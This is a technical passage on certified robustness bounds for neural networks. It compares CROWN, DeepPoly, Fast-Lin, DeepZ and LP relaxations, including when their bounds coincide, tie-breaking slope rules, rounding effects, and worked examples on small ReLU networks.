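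Zhu and colleagues turn this comparison into a test by running the real network on the input that minimises the relaxed bound and subtracting the bound from the output. The difference is at least as large as the true gap, because the real output can't be below the true minimum. For $\alpha=0$, the difference is $0.5-(-0.5)=1$, while the true gap is 0.5.

They also prove that a CROWN or Fast-Lin bound is exact if, at the minimising input, the real pre-activation of every unstable neuron is a point where the line used by the bound touches the ReLU. This point is 0 for the lower line, and $l$ or $u$ for the upper line. The example meets this condition with $\alpha=0.5$ and $t=0$, so a bound can be exact even when the network has unstable neurons.

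Zhu and colleagues penalized both kinds of mismatch during training. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, at $\epsilon=0.1$, the proven upper bound on the error fell from 14.85% to 13.32%, but the error on unperturbed images rose from 3.65% to 4.73%.

### Any pair of linear bounds

Salman and colleagues derive the dual solution in a more general form, in which the lines need not be sides of the triangle. Suppose each neuron has one lower and one upper line,

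$$\underline m\,\hat z+\underline q\;\le\;z\;\le\;\overline m\,\hat z+\overline q ,$$

valid for $l\le\hat z\le u$. Their Lagrangian keeps $\hat z$ inside $[l,u]$, as the previous section described. Once they have merged the multipliers of the two lines into one signed variable, $\hat\nu$ in the notation here, an unstable neuron contributes

$$\min_{l\le\hat z\le u}\Bigl(\nu-\overline m[\hat\nu]_++\underline m[\hat\nu]_-\Bigr)\hat z\;-\;\overline q\,[\hat\nu]_++\underline q\,[\hat\nu]_-$$

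to the dual objective.

In Wong and Kolter's dual, $\hat z$ can take any real value, so its coefficient has to be zero. Here $\hat z$ is bounded, the minimum is finite for every $\nu$, and every $\nu$ gives a valid bound. Salman and colleagues choose $\nu$ greedily. Working from the output to the input, they take the value that makes the neuron's own contribution as large as possible and ignore its effect on earlier layers. Because $l<0<u$, the minimum of the first term is negative unless the bracket is zero. The greedy choice is therefore

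$$\nu=\overline m\,[\hat\nu]_+-\underline m\,[\hat\nu]_- ,$$

followed by multiplication with the transposed weights to reach the next layer down. For stable neurons the two lines coincide, and the same formula gives the optimal value.

With $\mathcal S$ for the input set, which may be any convex set, the resulting lower bound is

$$\min_{z_1\in\mathcal S}\bigl(-\hat\nu_1^\top z_1\bigr)-\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}b_i^\top\nu_{i+1}-\sum_{i=2}^{k-1}\sum_j\Bigl(\overline q_{i,j}[\hat\nu_{i,j}]_+-\underline q_{i,j}[\hat\nu_{i,j}]_-\Bigr).$$

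The upper side of the triangle has $\overline q=-sl$, and a lower line through the origin has $\underline q=0$. With these values the last sum becomes $\sum l[\nu]_+$, and the bound is Wong and Kolter's $J$. Salman and colleagues state that their $\mu$ and $\lambda$ are Wong and Kolter's $\nu$ and $\hat\nu$.

Their printed formula has the wrong sign on the upper intercept $\overline q$, both in the main text and in the appendix. The sign should be minus, as follows from their Lagrangian, and De Palma and colleagues print it correctly. The error gives a false lower bound on $-f$ in the one-input example. There $\hat\nu_2=(1,-0.5)$, so the unstable neuron uses its upper line, with intercept 0.5. The correct formula gives a lower bound of $-0.5$ on $-f$, which means $f\le 0.5$, and $f$ attains this value at both ends of the interval. The printed formula gives $+0.5$, which would mean $f\le -0.5$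 everywhere, although $f$ is never negative.

De Palma and colleagues say that CROWN, DeepPoly, and Wong and Kolter's method all evaluate the dual at one particular point. Like Salman and colleagues, they call this point suboptimal, but it is optimal for the chosen pair of lines if the intermediate bounds meet a certain condition.

Looser lines also give dual feasible solutions of the triangle LP. For example, Zhang and colleagues allow the upper line of an unstable ReLU to be steeper than the side of the triangle, $z\le m(\hat z-l)$ with $m>s$. We get this line by adding the upper side with weight $m/s$ to $z\ge 0$ with weight $m/s-1$. Both weights are positive, so this dual solution has the overlap that Wong and Kolter exclude. More generally, any linear inequality that holds for the ReLU on $[l,u]$ also holds on the triangle, because the triangle is the convex hull of the graph. By LP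 duality, some non-negative combination of the three sides then implies the inequality. A backward pass with any sound lines for the unstable neurons therefore gives a bound of at most $p_{\mathrm{LP}}$.

The general formula also applies to sigmoid and tanh networks, but the greedy argument can fail for them. If a sigmoid neuron's input $\hat z$ lies in $[1,2]$, it is always positive, so raising $\nu$ raises the neuron's own contribution without limit and no $\nu$ maximizes it. The $\nu$ that makes the bracket zero still gives a valid bound, because weak duality holds for every $\nu$. CROWN's backward pass computes this value, with the sign reversed, when it replaces the sigmoid with one of its two bounding lines.

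## When the backward pass solves its linear program exactly

The backward pass uses one lower and one upper line for each neuron, so it can be fairly compared with a linear program that contains only those lines. Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) proved in *Fastened CROWN* that CROWN's bound is the exact optimum of this program if the intermediate bounds come from the same lines. In that case, an LP solver would take longer to compute the same bound.

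### The two-constraint LP

With each neuron's lines written as $\underline m\hat z+\underline q$ and $\overline m\hat z+\overline q$, as in the previous section, the *two-constraint LP* is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & c^\top \hat z_k \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \|z_1-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon, \\
& \hat z_{i+1}=W_iz_i+b_i, && 1\le i\le k-1,\\
& \underline m\,\hat z_{i,j}+\underline q\le z_{i,j}\le\overline m\,\hat z_{i,j}+\overline q, && 2\le i\le k-1,\\
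& l_{i,j}\le\hat z_{i,j}\le u_{i,j}, && 2\le i\le k-1.
\end{aligned}
$$

We write $p_2$ for the program's optimum. The last row holds the *interval constraints*, which both Lyu and colleagues and Salman and colleagues include. When the backward pass carries a bound back, it doesn't use these constraints; it only adds up line inequalities and minimises over the ball. Its result is therefore a lower bound on the objective at every feasible point of the program, so $p_{\mathrm{back}}\le p_2$.

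### Self-consistency

A verifier makes many backward passes, one or more for each hidden layer and a final one for the specification. The passes are *self-consistent* if they all use the same pair of lines for any given neuron. One pass may still use the lower line and another the upper, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient.

CROWN's adaptive rule and DeepPoly's rule satisfy this condition. Both rules determine a neuron's lines from $l$ and $u$ alone, and every later pass reuses those lines. A verifier breaks the condition if it changes the slopes after computing the intermediate bounds, or tunes them separately for each neuron it bounds. Intermediate bounds from a different method can also break it.

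Lyu and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that $p_{\mathrm{back}}=p_2$ under self-consistency. The same holds for upper bounds, with a maximum in place of the minimum.

### A proof by running the relaxed network forwards

To prove the theorem, we construct a feasible point of the program with objective value $p_{\mathrm{back}}$. Let $z_1^*$ be an input in the ball that minimises the final linear function of the backward pass. We compute the pre-activations $\hat z_2^*=W_1z_1^*+b_1$ and set each neuron's output to the value, at its pre-activation, of the line that the pass chose for it. We repeat this for each layer up to the output.

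The objective value at this point equals the bound from the backward pass, $c^\top\hat z_k^*=p_{\mathrm{back}}$. The pass replaced each term $a_{i,j}z_{i,j}$ by $a_{i,j}$ times a line, and $z_{i,j}^*$ lies on that line, so every inequality in the pass holds with equality here.

It remains to show that the point is feasible, which we do by induction over the layers.

1. The bounds on the first hidden layer are exact over the ball, so $\hat z_2^*$ lies within them.
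2. Suppose that the pre-activations of layers 2 to $i$ lie within their intervals. On its interval, a neuron's lower line is never above its upper line, because the activation function runs between them. A value on either line therefore satisfies both inequalities, and the point meets all line constraints up to layer $i$.
3. The bound $l_{i+1,j}$ came from a backward pass that added up line inequalities for layers 2 to $i$. By self-consistency, these are the inequalities that the point has just met, so $\hat z_{i+1,j}^*\ge l_{i+1,j}$. The same argument gives $\hat z_{i+1,j}^*\le u_{i+1,j}$.

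The point is therefore feasible, so $p_2\le p_{\mathrm{back}}$, and the two numbers are equal. The argument does not depend on the ReLU, so it also covers sigmoid and tanh networks.

Step 3 applies to every point that satisfies the line constraints. Under self-consistency, the interval constraints are therefore redundant, and removing them leaves $p_2$ unchanged. DeepPoly's domain invariant, that the concrete intervals contain $\gamma(a)$, is the same property.

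DeepPoly's two-input network provides a check. Its upper bound of 5.5 on $x_{11}$ came from a linear function with its maximum at $x_1=x_2=1$. At this input, $x_3=2$ and $x_4=0$, and the upper lines give $x_5=2$ and $x_6=1$. Then $x_7=x_9=3$, $x_8=1$, $x_{10}=1.5$ and $x_{11}=3+1.5+1=5.5$. Every value lies within DeepPoly's intervals, with $x_7$ at its upper bound. The point also satisfies the triangle constraints that DeepPoly dropped, such as $x_6\ge x_4$, so the triangle LP with these intermediate bounds cannot give an upper bound below 5.5.

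### A failure with two neurons

Let the input $t$ range over $[-1,1]$ and pass it through two ReLUs in a row:

$$\hat z_2=t,\qquad z_2=\max(0,\hat z_2),\qquad \hat z_3=z_2,\qquad z_3=\max(0,\hat z_3).$$

The output is $z_3$, and its true minimum is 0. The first neuron is unstable. With lower slope 1 its lines are $t\le z_2\le\tfrac12(t+1)$.

Suppose that interval arithmetic supplies the bounds for the second neuron. A ReLU with inputs in $[-1,1]$ has outputs in $[0,1]$, so $0\le\hat z_3\le 1$. The second neuron is then active, with $z_3=\hat z_3$, and the backward pass gives

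$$z_3=\hat z_3=z_2\ge t\ge -1 .$$

The two-constraint LP contains the constraint $\hat z_3\ge 0$, so its optimum is 0. The proof breaks down in the forward run, which starts at $t=-1$ and gives $z_2=-1$ and then $\hat z_3=-1$, a value of $\hat z_3$ outside the interval.

The same mismatch can occur when CROWN replaces interval arithmetic. A CROWN pass with lower slope 0 also proves $\hat z_3\ge 0$, and if the final pass then uses slope 1, it again returns $-1$. If the final pass keeps slope 0, both the pass and the LP return 0.

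Equality can also hold when the bounds come from interval arithmetic. If every unstable neuron has lower slope 0 and the usual upper line, the lines confine its output to $[0,u]$ whenever its input lies in $[l,u]$. Interval arithmetic assumes the same range, so the lines already imply the interval constraints and the forward run stays feasible. Self-consistency is therefore sufficient for equality but not necessary.

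### Which intervals the constraints imply

With the full triangle, the three inequalities for an unstable neuron already imply $l\le\hat z\le u$, as the first section showed. Two lines imply much less. Combining $z\ge\alpha\hat z$ with $z\le s(\hat z-l)$, where $s=u/(u-l)$, leaves

$$(\alpha-s)\,\hat z\le -s\,l .$$

This reduces to $\hat z\ge l$ with no upper limit when $\alpha=0$, and to $\hat z\le u$ with no lower limit when $\alpha=1$. Slopes in between give one limit that lies outside $[l,u]$, except the parallel slope $\alpha=s$, which gives none. A stable neuron has only the equation $z=\hat z$ or $z=0$, which does not restrict $\hat z$. Earlier layers must supply any remaining limits, and self-consistency guarantees that they do.

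In the two-neuron example the affected neuron is stable, but the backward pass and the LP can also differ when it is unstable. If the second pre-activation is instead $\hat z_3=z_2-0.25$, with interval $[-0.25,0.75]$, and both neurons have lower slope 1, the backward pass returns $-1.25$ and the LP returns $-0.25$.

In both cases, the LP would agree with the backward pass if we deleted the interval constraints. Deleting them doesn't always make the two agree, because the lower line can rise above the upper one outside $[l,u]$. In the example from the section on the dual network, a ReLU has the exact range $[-0.1,0.4]$, and no backward pass gives a bound above $-0.6$. If that neuron has lower slope 1, its two lines cross at $\hat z=0.4$. No feasible point has $\hat z>0.4$, so the LP returns $-0.4$ even without interval constraints.

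### The missing multipliers

In the dual, each interval constraint has its own multiplier, which the backward pass in effect sets to zero. In the two-neuron example, the LP's proof that $z_3\ge 0$ combines $z_3=\hat z_3$ with the constraint $\hat z_3\ge 0$, whose multiplier is 1.

In Salman and colleagues' dual, where $\hat z$ stays inside $[l,u]$, the second neuron has $\hat\nu_3=-1$ and contributes

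$$\min_{0\le\hat z_3\le 1}(\nu_3+1)\,\hat z_3 ,$$

which is 0 for every $\nu_3\ge -1$. The backward pass corresponds to $\nu_3=-1$, which leads to the bound $-1$. Choosing $\nu_3=0$ passes nothing on to the first layer and gives the LP's optimum of 0.

Salman and colleagues state that the backward pass's choice is optimal at every stable neuron, including $\nu=\hat\nu$ at an active neuron. The example shows that this choice may not be optimal if the program keeps a separate interval constraint on the neuron. At unstable neurons, the supposedly suboptimal choice is optimal for the given lines when self-consistency holds.

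An appendix to their paper contains a more extreme case, which they use to show that a standard condition for strong duality can fail. The input again ranges over $[-1,1]$, but the second pre-activation is $z_2-1$, with a prescribed interval of $[0,1]$. Such an interval can arise in branch and bound, when the search switches a neuron on. It forces $z_2=1$ and therefore $t=1$, so the LP's minimum for the second neuron's output is 0. A backward pass with lower slope $\alpha$ at the first neuron returns $-1-\alpha$, because it minimizes over the whole input range without applying the restriction on the later neuron.

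### When tighter lines give tighter bounds

On a given interval, one lower line is tighter than another if it is never below the other, and one upper line is tighter than another if it is never above the other. Lyu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that if two runs of CROWN on the same problem are both self-consistent and the first has tighter lines, then the first run's bounds are at least as tight as the second's.

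The proof uses Theorem 1, which expresses both bounds as LP optima. The intervals of the first hidden layer are the same in both runs. Tighter lines on that layer shrink the feasible set, so the interval of each neuron in the next layer lies within its interval from the run with looser lines. The same argument applies to each later layer up to the output. The proof needs the interval constraints because a line that is tighter on $[l,u]$ may be looser outside it.

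For an unstable ReLU, any valid upper line is at least 0 at input $l$ and at least $u$ at input $u$, so it lies on or above the upper side of the triangle. By the theorem, the steeper upper lines that Zhang and colleagues permit therefore never improve a self-consistent bound. Similarly, for every valid lower line, some line through the origin with slope between 0 and 1 is at least as tight.

Theorem 2 does not determine which of these slopes to use. Two lower bounds with different slopes cross at the origin, so each is tighter on one side and neither is tighter on the whole interval. Minimising the area between the upper and lower bounding lines is one way to choose a slope.

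Without self-consistency, tighter lines can make the bound worse. In the two-neuron example with slope 1 at the first neuron, computing the second neuron's interval with the same lines gives $[-1,1]$, so the second neuron is unstable. With lower slope 0 there, the backward pass returns 0. Interval arithmetic gives the tighter interval $[0,1]$, which makes the second neuron active. Its exact equation $z_3=\hat z_3$ then replaces the two lines and is tighter than they are on $[0,1]$. Yet the bound falls from 0 to $-1$, because the pass uses this equation at $\hat z_3=-1$, where it lies below the old lower line $z_3\ge 0$.

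So better intermediate bounds do not guarantee a better final bound. Both final bounds are valid, however, so a verifier that has computed both can keep the higher one.

### The "mild conditions" in recent papers

Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, write that back-substitution gives the same bounds as an LP solver on the two-constraint LP "under mild conditions". They cite Salman and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues for this but do not list the conditions. Their appendix on back-substitution proves only that the bound is sound.

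The main condition is self-consistency, and how restrictive it is depends on how the verifier treats its slopes. Kern and colleagues compute intermediate bounds by applying back-substitution recursively, and they optimise the slopes by gradient descent. The theorem applies at each step of the descent if every recursive call uses the current slopes, but it may not apply if the verifier holds the intermediate bounds fixed while the slopes change.

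Other methods deliberately mix bounds from different sources. *BernBRS* (2026), a reachability method for networks whose activations are Bernstein polynomials, records a bound at every layer during back-substitution and keeps the tightest. In the two-neuron example, it would bound $\hat z_3$ by 0, from the known range of $z_2$, instead of by the $-1$ found at the input. This bound is tighter, but a later pass with slope 1 at the first neuron would no longer solve its LP.

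*GEAR* (2026), a solver for nonlinear optimisation problems, can use a problem's own constraints to tighten intermediate intervals. The resulting linear bound holds only for inputs that satisfy those constraints, not on the whole input box. Self-consistency alone does not establish where the bound is sound, which is a separate question from how tight it is.

*GEAR* also notes that stored linear bounds on several outputs can be combined with non-negative weights, but that a new backward pass on the combined output may give a different result. For self-consistent passes with the same lines, Theorem 1 shows that the new pass gives a bound at least as tight. The combined bound holds at every feasible point of the two-constraint LP, so its minimum over the input set is at most $p_2$, and the new pass attains $p_2$.

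## When the three methods give the same number and when they do not

The proof that a CROWN bound equals the value of the dual network assumes that both use the same lower slopes and intermediate bounds. In practice, each verifier chooses its own slopes and computes its own intermediate bounds, so two verifiers can run the same backward pass on the same network and return different numbers.

### What has to agree

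In exact arithmetic, any two of the methods return the same bound on a ReLU network if they agree on

- the input set;
- the specification, with any difference between outputs folded into the last layer before the pass starts;
- the intermediate bounds of every hidden neuron;
- the lower slope at every unstable neuron (the upper line is the upper side of the triangle in all of them);
- the length of the pass, which has to run all the way back to the input.

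If each method computes its own intermediate bounds by full backward passes, a shared slope rule is enough to satisfy the third and fourth conditions. The bounds of the first hidden layer are exact, so both methods start from the same $l$ and $u$ and choose the same slopes there. Their backward passes then give the same bounds for the second hidden layer, so they choose the same slopes there too, and the same argument applies to each later layer up to the output.

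DeepPoly's two-input network shows what happens when one condition fails and the others hold:

| Change | Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 1 instead of 0 at $x_5$ and $x_6$ | Lower bound on $x_7$ | 0 | $-2$ |
| Intermediate bounds from interval arithmetic | Upper bound on $\max(0,x_7-1)$ | 2 | 2.25 |
| Outputs bounded separately | Lower bound on $x_{11}-x_{12}$ | 1 | $-1$ |
| Box around the $\ell_2$ unit ball instead of the ball | Upper bound on $x_3$ | 1.41 | 2 |
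| Back-substitution stops at $x_5$ and $x_6$ | Upper bound on $x_7$ | 3 | 4 |

If the lower bounding line has slope $\alpha$ at both ReLU neurons, then $x_7=x_5+x_6\ge\alpha(x_3+x_4)=2\alpha x_1$. Since $x_1\ge-1$, the lower bound on $x_7$ is $-2\alpha$. Slopes of 0, 0.5 and 1 give bounds of 0, $-1$ and $-2$.

In the second row, the final bound depends on how the intermediate bounds are computed. This row adds a neuron with pre-activation $x_7-1$. Back-substitution gives it the range $[-1,2]$, and interval arithmetic gives $[-1,3]$, so the upper lines are $\tfrac23x_7$ and $\tfrac34x_7$, respectively. Since $x_7\le 3$ in both passes, the upper bounds are 2 and 2.25, while the true maximum is 1.

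In the main text of the CROWN paper, Zhang and colleagues define the certified radius without folding, by subtracting the rival class's upper bound from the true class's lower bound. They mention folding only in a footnote, as an improvement that Fast-Lin also uses. A program that follows the main formula will not match DeepPoly or Wong and Kolter's method, because both fold. The previous section's argument about combining stored bounds on several outputs shows that folding never loosens the bound when the passes are self-consistent.

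DeepPoly has to enclose an $\ell_2$ ball in a box, which loosens the bound. For images, however, a box can exclude impossible pixel values. With $\epsilon=0.1$, a box can restrict a black pixel, which has value 0, to $[0,0.1]$, whereas the $\ell_\infty$ ball also includes negative values down to $-0.1$. If one tool clips pixels to the valid range and another does not, they compute bounds over different input sets.

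Stopping the backward pass early saves time but never tightens a DeepPoly bound, because the full pass finds the exact minimum over the points that satisfy the polyhedral constraints. All of these points lie inside the stored intervals, so minimizing over the intervals can't give a higher lower bound.

### Two slope rules

Salman and colleagues sort the methods by how they choose the lower line. Fast-Lin, DeepZ, Neurify and Wong and Kolter's default all use the slope $u/(u-l)$, which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. CROWN and DeepPoly use a slope of 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area between the two lines. Neurify starts from the same bound as Fast-Lin but adds a branch-and-bound search, so it can settle cases that Fast-Lin leaves open.

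DeepZ, an earlier verifier from the group behind DeepPoly, looks quite different from the rest because it runs forwards. It represents each neuron by an *affine form*, a constant plus a weighted sum of noise symbols that each range over $[-1,1]$. The set of points that such forms describe together is called a zonotope. At an unstable neuron, DeepZ adds a new symbol $\eta$ and sets

$$z=s\hat z+\mu+\mu\eta,\qquad s=\frac{u}{u-l},\qquad \mu=-\frac{s\,l}{2},$$

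which covers exactly the strip between the two parallel lines.

In the two-input network the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ already range over $[-1,1]$ and can serve as noise symbols. The first two unstable neurons become $x_5=0.5x_3+0.5+0.5\eta_5$ and $x_6=0.5x_4+0.5+0.5\eta_6$. Adding them gives

$$x_7=x_1+1+0.5\eta_5+0.5\eta_6,$$

with range $[-1,3]$. Wong and Kolter's Algorithm 1 gave the same interval.

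The agreement holds in general. If the output being bounded has coefficient $a$ on $z$, the worst value of $\eta$ contributes $a\mu-|a|\mu$. This is 0 for $a\ge 0$ and $-a\,s\,l$ for $a<0$, the same constant that a backward pass picks up from the upper line. Everything else is multiplication by fixed matrices, which gives the same result from the front or from the back. CROWN and DeepPoly cannot run forwards in this way, because their slope at a neuron depends on the sign of a coefficient that comes from later layers.

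### What the published statements rest on

In the DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues state that two parallel-slope methods, DeepZ and Fast-Lin, can be shown to have the same precision on feedforward ReLU networks. They ran both on an MNIST network with 610 hidden units at six values of $\epsilon$. The two tools verified the same share of images at each value, and DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster.

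There is less evidence that CROWN and DeepPoly give the same bounds. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) write in *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* that DeepPoly has the same precision as CROWN, but they say this when introducing an experiment in which they ran DeepPoly and not CROWN. Salman and colleagues quote the statement to support their stronger claim that the bounds are numerically identical. Their only other support is the translation of notation. Baader and colleagues call the two methods mathematically identical but give no argument for it.

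"Precision" in the two papers by Singh and colleagues is the percentage of images that a tool certifies. Equal percentages are weaker evidence than equal bounds, since two tools can certify the same number of images while computing different bounds. Equality of the bounds follows from the dictionary between the two papers and the layer-by-layer argument above, provided that the slope rules agree, which they do except when $u=-l$.

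### Ties

When slopes 0 and 1 give the same area, CROWN uses 1 and DeepPoly uses 0. DeepPoly's general definition selects the slope with the smaller area but does not cover ties, so the choice of 0 comes only from the worked example in the DeepPoly paper.

That example has a tie at each of its three unstable neurons. If CROWN's rule replaces DeepPoly's, $x_7$ gets the range $[-2,3]$ and becomes unstable with slope 1, while $x_8$ gets $[-3,3]$, another tie. All four ReLUs now have slope 1. For the difference of the two outputs this gives

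$$x_{11}-x_{12}=x_9+1\;\ge\;x_7+1\;\ge\;x_3+x_4+1\;=\;2x_1+1\;\ge\;-1 .$$

The next table compares the two rules with the parallel slope:

| Quantity | True value | DeepPoly | Parallel slope | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of $x_7$ | $[0,2]$ | $[0,3]$ | $[-1,3]$ | $[-2,3]$ |
| Range of $x_8$ | $[-2,2]$ | $[-2,2]$ | $[-2,2]$ | $[-3,3]$ |
| Maximum of $x_{11}$ | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Minimum of $x_{11}-x_{12}$ | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | $-1$ |

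On the network used to introduce DeepPoly, CROWN with its published rule fails to prove the property that DeepPoly and even the older parallel-slope methods prove. The two methods are therefore not strictly identical, but changing one inequality sign in either program makes their rules match.

Baader and colleagues study two simplified methods, DeepPoly-0 and DeepPoly-1, each of which uses a single lower slope for all unstable neurons. On this network, DeepPoly coincides with DeepPoly-0 and CROWN coincides with DeepPoly-1.

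Neither convention is better in general. The one-input network in the first section also has a tie, at its first neuron. CROWN uses slope 1 there and gets a bound of $-0.2$, while DeepPoly uses slope 0 and gets $-0.7$.

In the first hidden layer, $l$ and $u$ are equally far on either side of $w^\top x+b$, the pre-activation at the centre of the ball, so a tie occurs only when this value is exactly 0. With trained weights that would be a coincidence, unless the centre is the zero vector and the neuron has no bias, as in the two-input network. In practice, the disagreement will mostly affect small examples and handwritten tests.

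### Neither rule always gives the better bound

Ties aside, the least-area rule can lose to the parallel slope, and the parallel slope can lose to it. Let $t$ range over $[-1,3]$ and take

$$f_w(t)=\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t+1)+w,\qquad 0\le w\le 1 .$$

The second neuron is active, so $f_w(t)=\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-wt$, and the true minimum is 0 for every such $w$. With lower slope $\alpha$ at the first neuron, the backward pass minimises $(\alpha-w)\,t$ over the interval. Since $u=3$ exceeds $-l=1$, CROWN and DeepPoly both use slope 1, while the parallel slope is $\tfrac34$.

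| Lower slope | $w=0$ | $w=\tfrac34$ | $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least area) | $-1$ | $-0.25$ | 0 |
| $\tfrac34$ (parallel) | $-0.75$ | 0 | $-0.75$ |
| 0 | 0 | $-2.25$ | $-3$ |

Each slope gives the best bound in one column. For $w=0$ the network is a single ReLU, and the least-area rule gives the worst bound of the three.

The average gap between the lower line and the ReLU over the neuron's range is the area between them divided by the width of the interval. Minimising it is sensible when nothing is known about the later layers. But the final bound depends on the gap at the input that minimises the final linear function, and that input depends on the weights of the other neurons. In the example, changing $w$ changes the best slope without changing $l$ or $u$, so no rule that uses only $l$ and $u$ can always choose the best slope.

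The least-area rule does better on average. Zhang and colleagues compared the radii that CROWN and Fast-Lin could certify on two large networks, averaging over 100 images with randomly chosen rival classes. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN's radii were 19% larger for the $\ell_1$ norm and 21% larger for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$. On a seven-layer network that classifies small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, they were 26% larger for all three norms. The radii were still small, with the CIFAR-10 average for $\ell_\infty$ rising from 0.00134 to 0.00169.

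*Boosting Robustness Certification* contains a counterexample, on a real network, to the claim that DeepPoly's bounds are always at least as tight as DeepZ's. Singh and colleagues ran both methods on ten networks, using the correctly classified images among the first 100 of each test set. DeepPoly certified more images on eight networks. Its largest lead was 32% to 13%, on an MNIST network with six layers of 200 neurons each. The methods tied at 97% on one network. On the last, a robustly trained convolutional MNIST network with 34,688 neurons, DeepZ certified 79% and DeepPoly 78% at $\epsilon=0.2$. The difference is about one image, but if the claim were true, DeepPoly would have certified every image that DeepZ did. DeepZ was also faster on this network, taking 7 seconds per image against DeepPoly's 61.

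The DeepPoly paper reports that DeepPoly is always more precise than DeepZ and Fast-Lin on its benchmarks, but this does not hold for every network.

### Rounding

Everything so far assumed exact arithmetic, but computers round. Two programs that implement the same formula can therefore return different last digits if they add the terms in a different order. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* gives an example in single precision, where 1 and $2^{-24}$ are both representable but their sum is not. Evaluating $2^{-24}+1-1$ from left to right gives 0, while computing $1-1$ first gives $2^{-24}$.

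A more serious problem is that rounding can push a computed lower bound above the true minimum. A computed bound of $10^{-9}$ does not prove that the true minimum is positive if the accumulated error could be larger. DeepPoly guards against this by replacing every coefficient in its constraints with a small interval. It rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the exact coefficient always lies inside. The slopes 0 and 1 need no rounding, but $u/(u-l)$ usually does.

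This also changes the sign rule. If the interval for a coefficient contains 0, its sign is unknown, and neither the lower nor the upper line is certain to be correct. Singh and colleagues then stop substituting for that variable and use its stored concrete interval, which gives a slightly looser bound than the formula does in exact arithmetic. They say Fast-Lin has no such protection and is unsound in floating-point arithmetic. However, it verified the same share of images as DeepZ, which rounds soundly, so the effect of unsound rounding was too small to show up in that comparison.

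When $u$ is close to $-l$, rounding can change much more than the last digit of a bound, because the least-area slope jumps from 0 to 1 as $u$ passes $-l$. The parallel slope varies continuously with $l$ and $u$. Suppose one program computes the range of $x_3$ and $x_4$ as $[-2,2]$ and another computes $[-2,2.000001]$. Under DeepPoly's rule, the first uses slope 0 and gets a lower bound of 0 on $x_7$, while the second uses slope 1 and gets $-2$. When testing two implementations against each other, it therefore helps to compare the slopes before looking for an error in the pass.

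### Cheaper intermediate bounds

Most of the running time goes into the intermediate bounds, so tools take shortcuts there. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* presents GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly that first runs interval arithmetic and tries to skip back-substitution where the intervals are good enough. For a network with $L$ layers of $N$ neurons, interval arithmetic takes only $O(LN^2)$ operations, against DeepPoly's $O(L^2N^3)$. The two approximations complement each other, since interval arithmetic is exact on a single ReLU and loses precision in the affine layers, while DeepPoly does the opposite. The paper reports that GPUPoly is as precise as DeepPoly and much faster on most networks, except those trained on adversarial examples from projected gradient descent, where the running times are the same.

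Skipping back-substitution for a neuron doesn't affect later passes if back-substitution would also have shown the neuron to be stable, because a stable neuron's equation, $z=\hat z$ or $z=0$, doesn't contain its bounds. But interval arithmetic sometimes shows that a neuron is stable when DeepPoly does not. Adding a bias of 0.1 to both $x_3$ and $x_4$ in the two-input network changes their ranges to $[-1.9,2.1]$. DeepPoly's lower lines then switch to slope 1, and its lower bound on $x_7$ falls to $-1.8$. Interval arithmetic still gives 0, because it adds two ReLU outputs whose lower bounds are 0. A tool that uses this result treats $x_7$ as active, while plain DeepPoly relaxes it, and from there on the two use different lines.

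To save computation, CROWN-IBP, a training method from 2020, takes all intermediate bounds from interval arithmetic and uses CROWN only for the final pass. Zhu and colleagues point out that CROWN then takes no more computation than Fast-Lin and recommend it for that setting. The resulting bound need not equal the full CROWN bound and can be looser or tighter. In the table of broken conditions, interval bounds raised the upper bound on $\max(0,x_7-1)$ from 2 to 2.25. In the original two-input network with CROWN's tie rule, they make $x_7$ active and narrow the range of $x_8$ from $[-3,3]$ to $[-2,2]$. The upper bound on $x_{11}$ then improves from 6 to 5.5, while the lower bound on $x_{11}-x_{12}$ stays at $-1$.

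## How far the bounds fall short of the triangle optimum

A single backward pass usually falls short of the triangle LP's optimum, which in turn falls short of the true minimum. The total shortfall has three parts:

- *Slope loss*: the final pass uses preset lower slopes instead of the slopes that reach the LP's optimum.
- *Interval loss*: the intermediate bounds are wider than the triangle LP would make them.
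- *Triangle loss*: the relaxation allows values that the network never takes, even when an LP solver has computed every bound.

Salman and colleagues compared three methods that differ only in where they use an LP solver. LP-GREEDY is Wong and Kolter's Algorithm 1 and uses no solver. LP-LAST takes its intermediate bounds from Algorithm 1 but solves the final LP exactly. LP-ALL solves LPs for the lower and upper bounds of every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then solves the final LP. LP-LAST removes the slope loss, LP-ALL also removes the interval loss, and the triangle loss remains.

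DeepPoly's two-input network can show all three losses. Suppose we want an upper bound on $8x_9-7x_7-x_1$, where neurons that are always active can carry $x_1$ and $x_7$ to the output. Since $x_7$ is never negative, $x_9=x_7$, and the expression equals $x_7-x_1$, whose true maximum is 1. But Algorithm 1 gives $x_7$ the range $[-1,3]$, so it bounds the ReLU above by the line $x_9\le\tfrac34(x_7+1)$, which bounds the expression above by $6-x_7-x_1$.

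| Method | Fact used about $x_7$ | Resulting expression | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP-GREEDY | $x_7\ge x_1$ | $6-2x_1$ | 8 |
| LP-LAST | $x_7\ge 0$ | $6-x_1$ | 7 |
| LP-ALL | range $[0,3]$, so $x_9=x_7\le x_1+2$ | $2$ | 2 |
| Exact | | | 1 |

One overly wide interval causes most of the loss here. DeepPoly's slopes give $x_7$ the range $[0,3]$, so DeepPoly also gets a bound of 2, without a solver. CROWN's tie rule gives $x_7$ the range $[-2,3]$ and a bound of 15. LP-GREEDY is therefore not a substitute for either method in interpreting the measurements below.

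### The 2019 experiment

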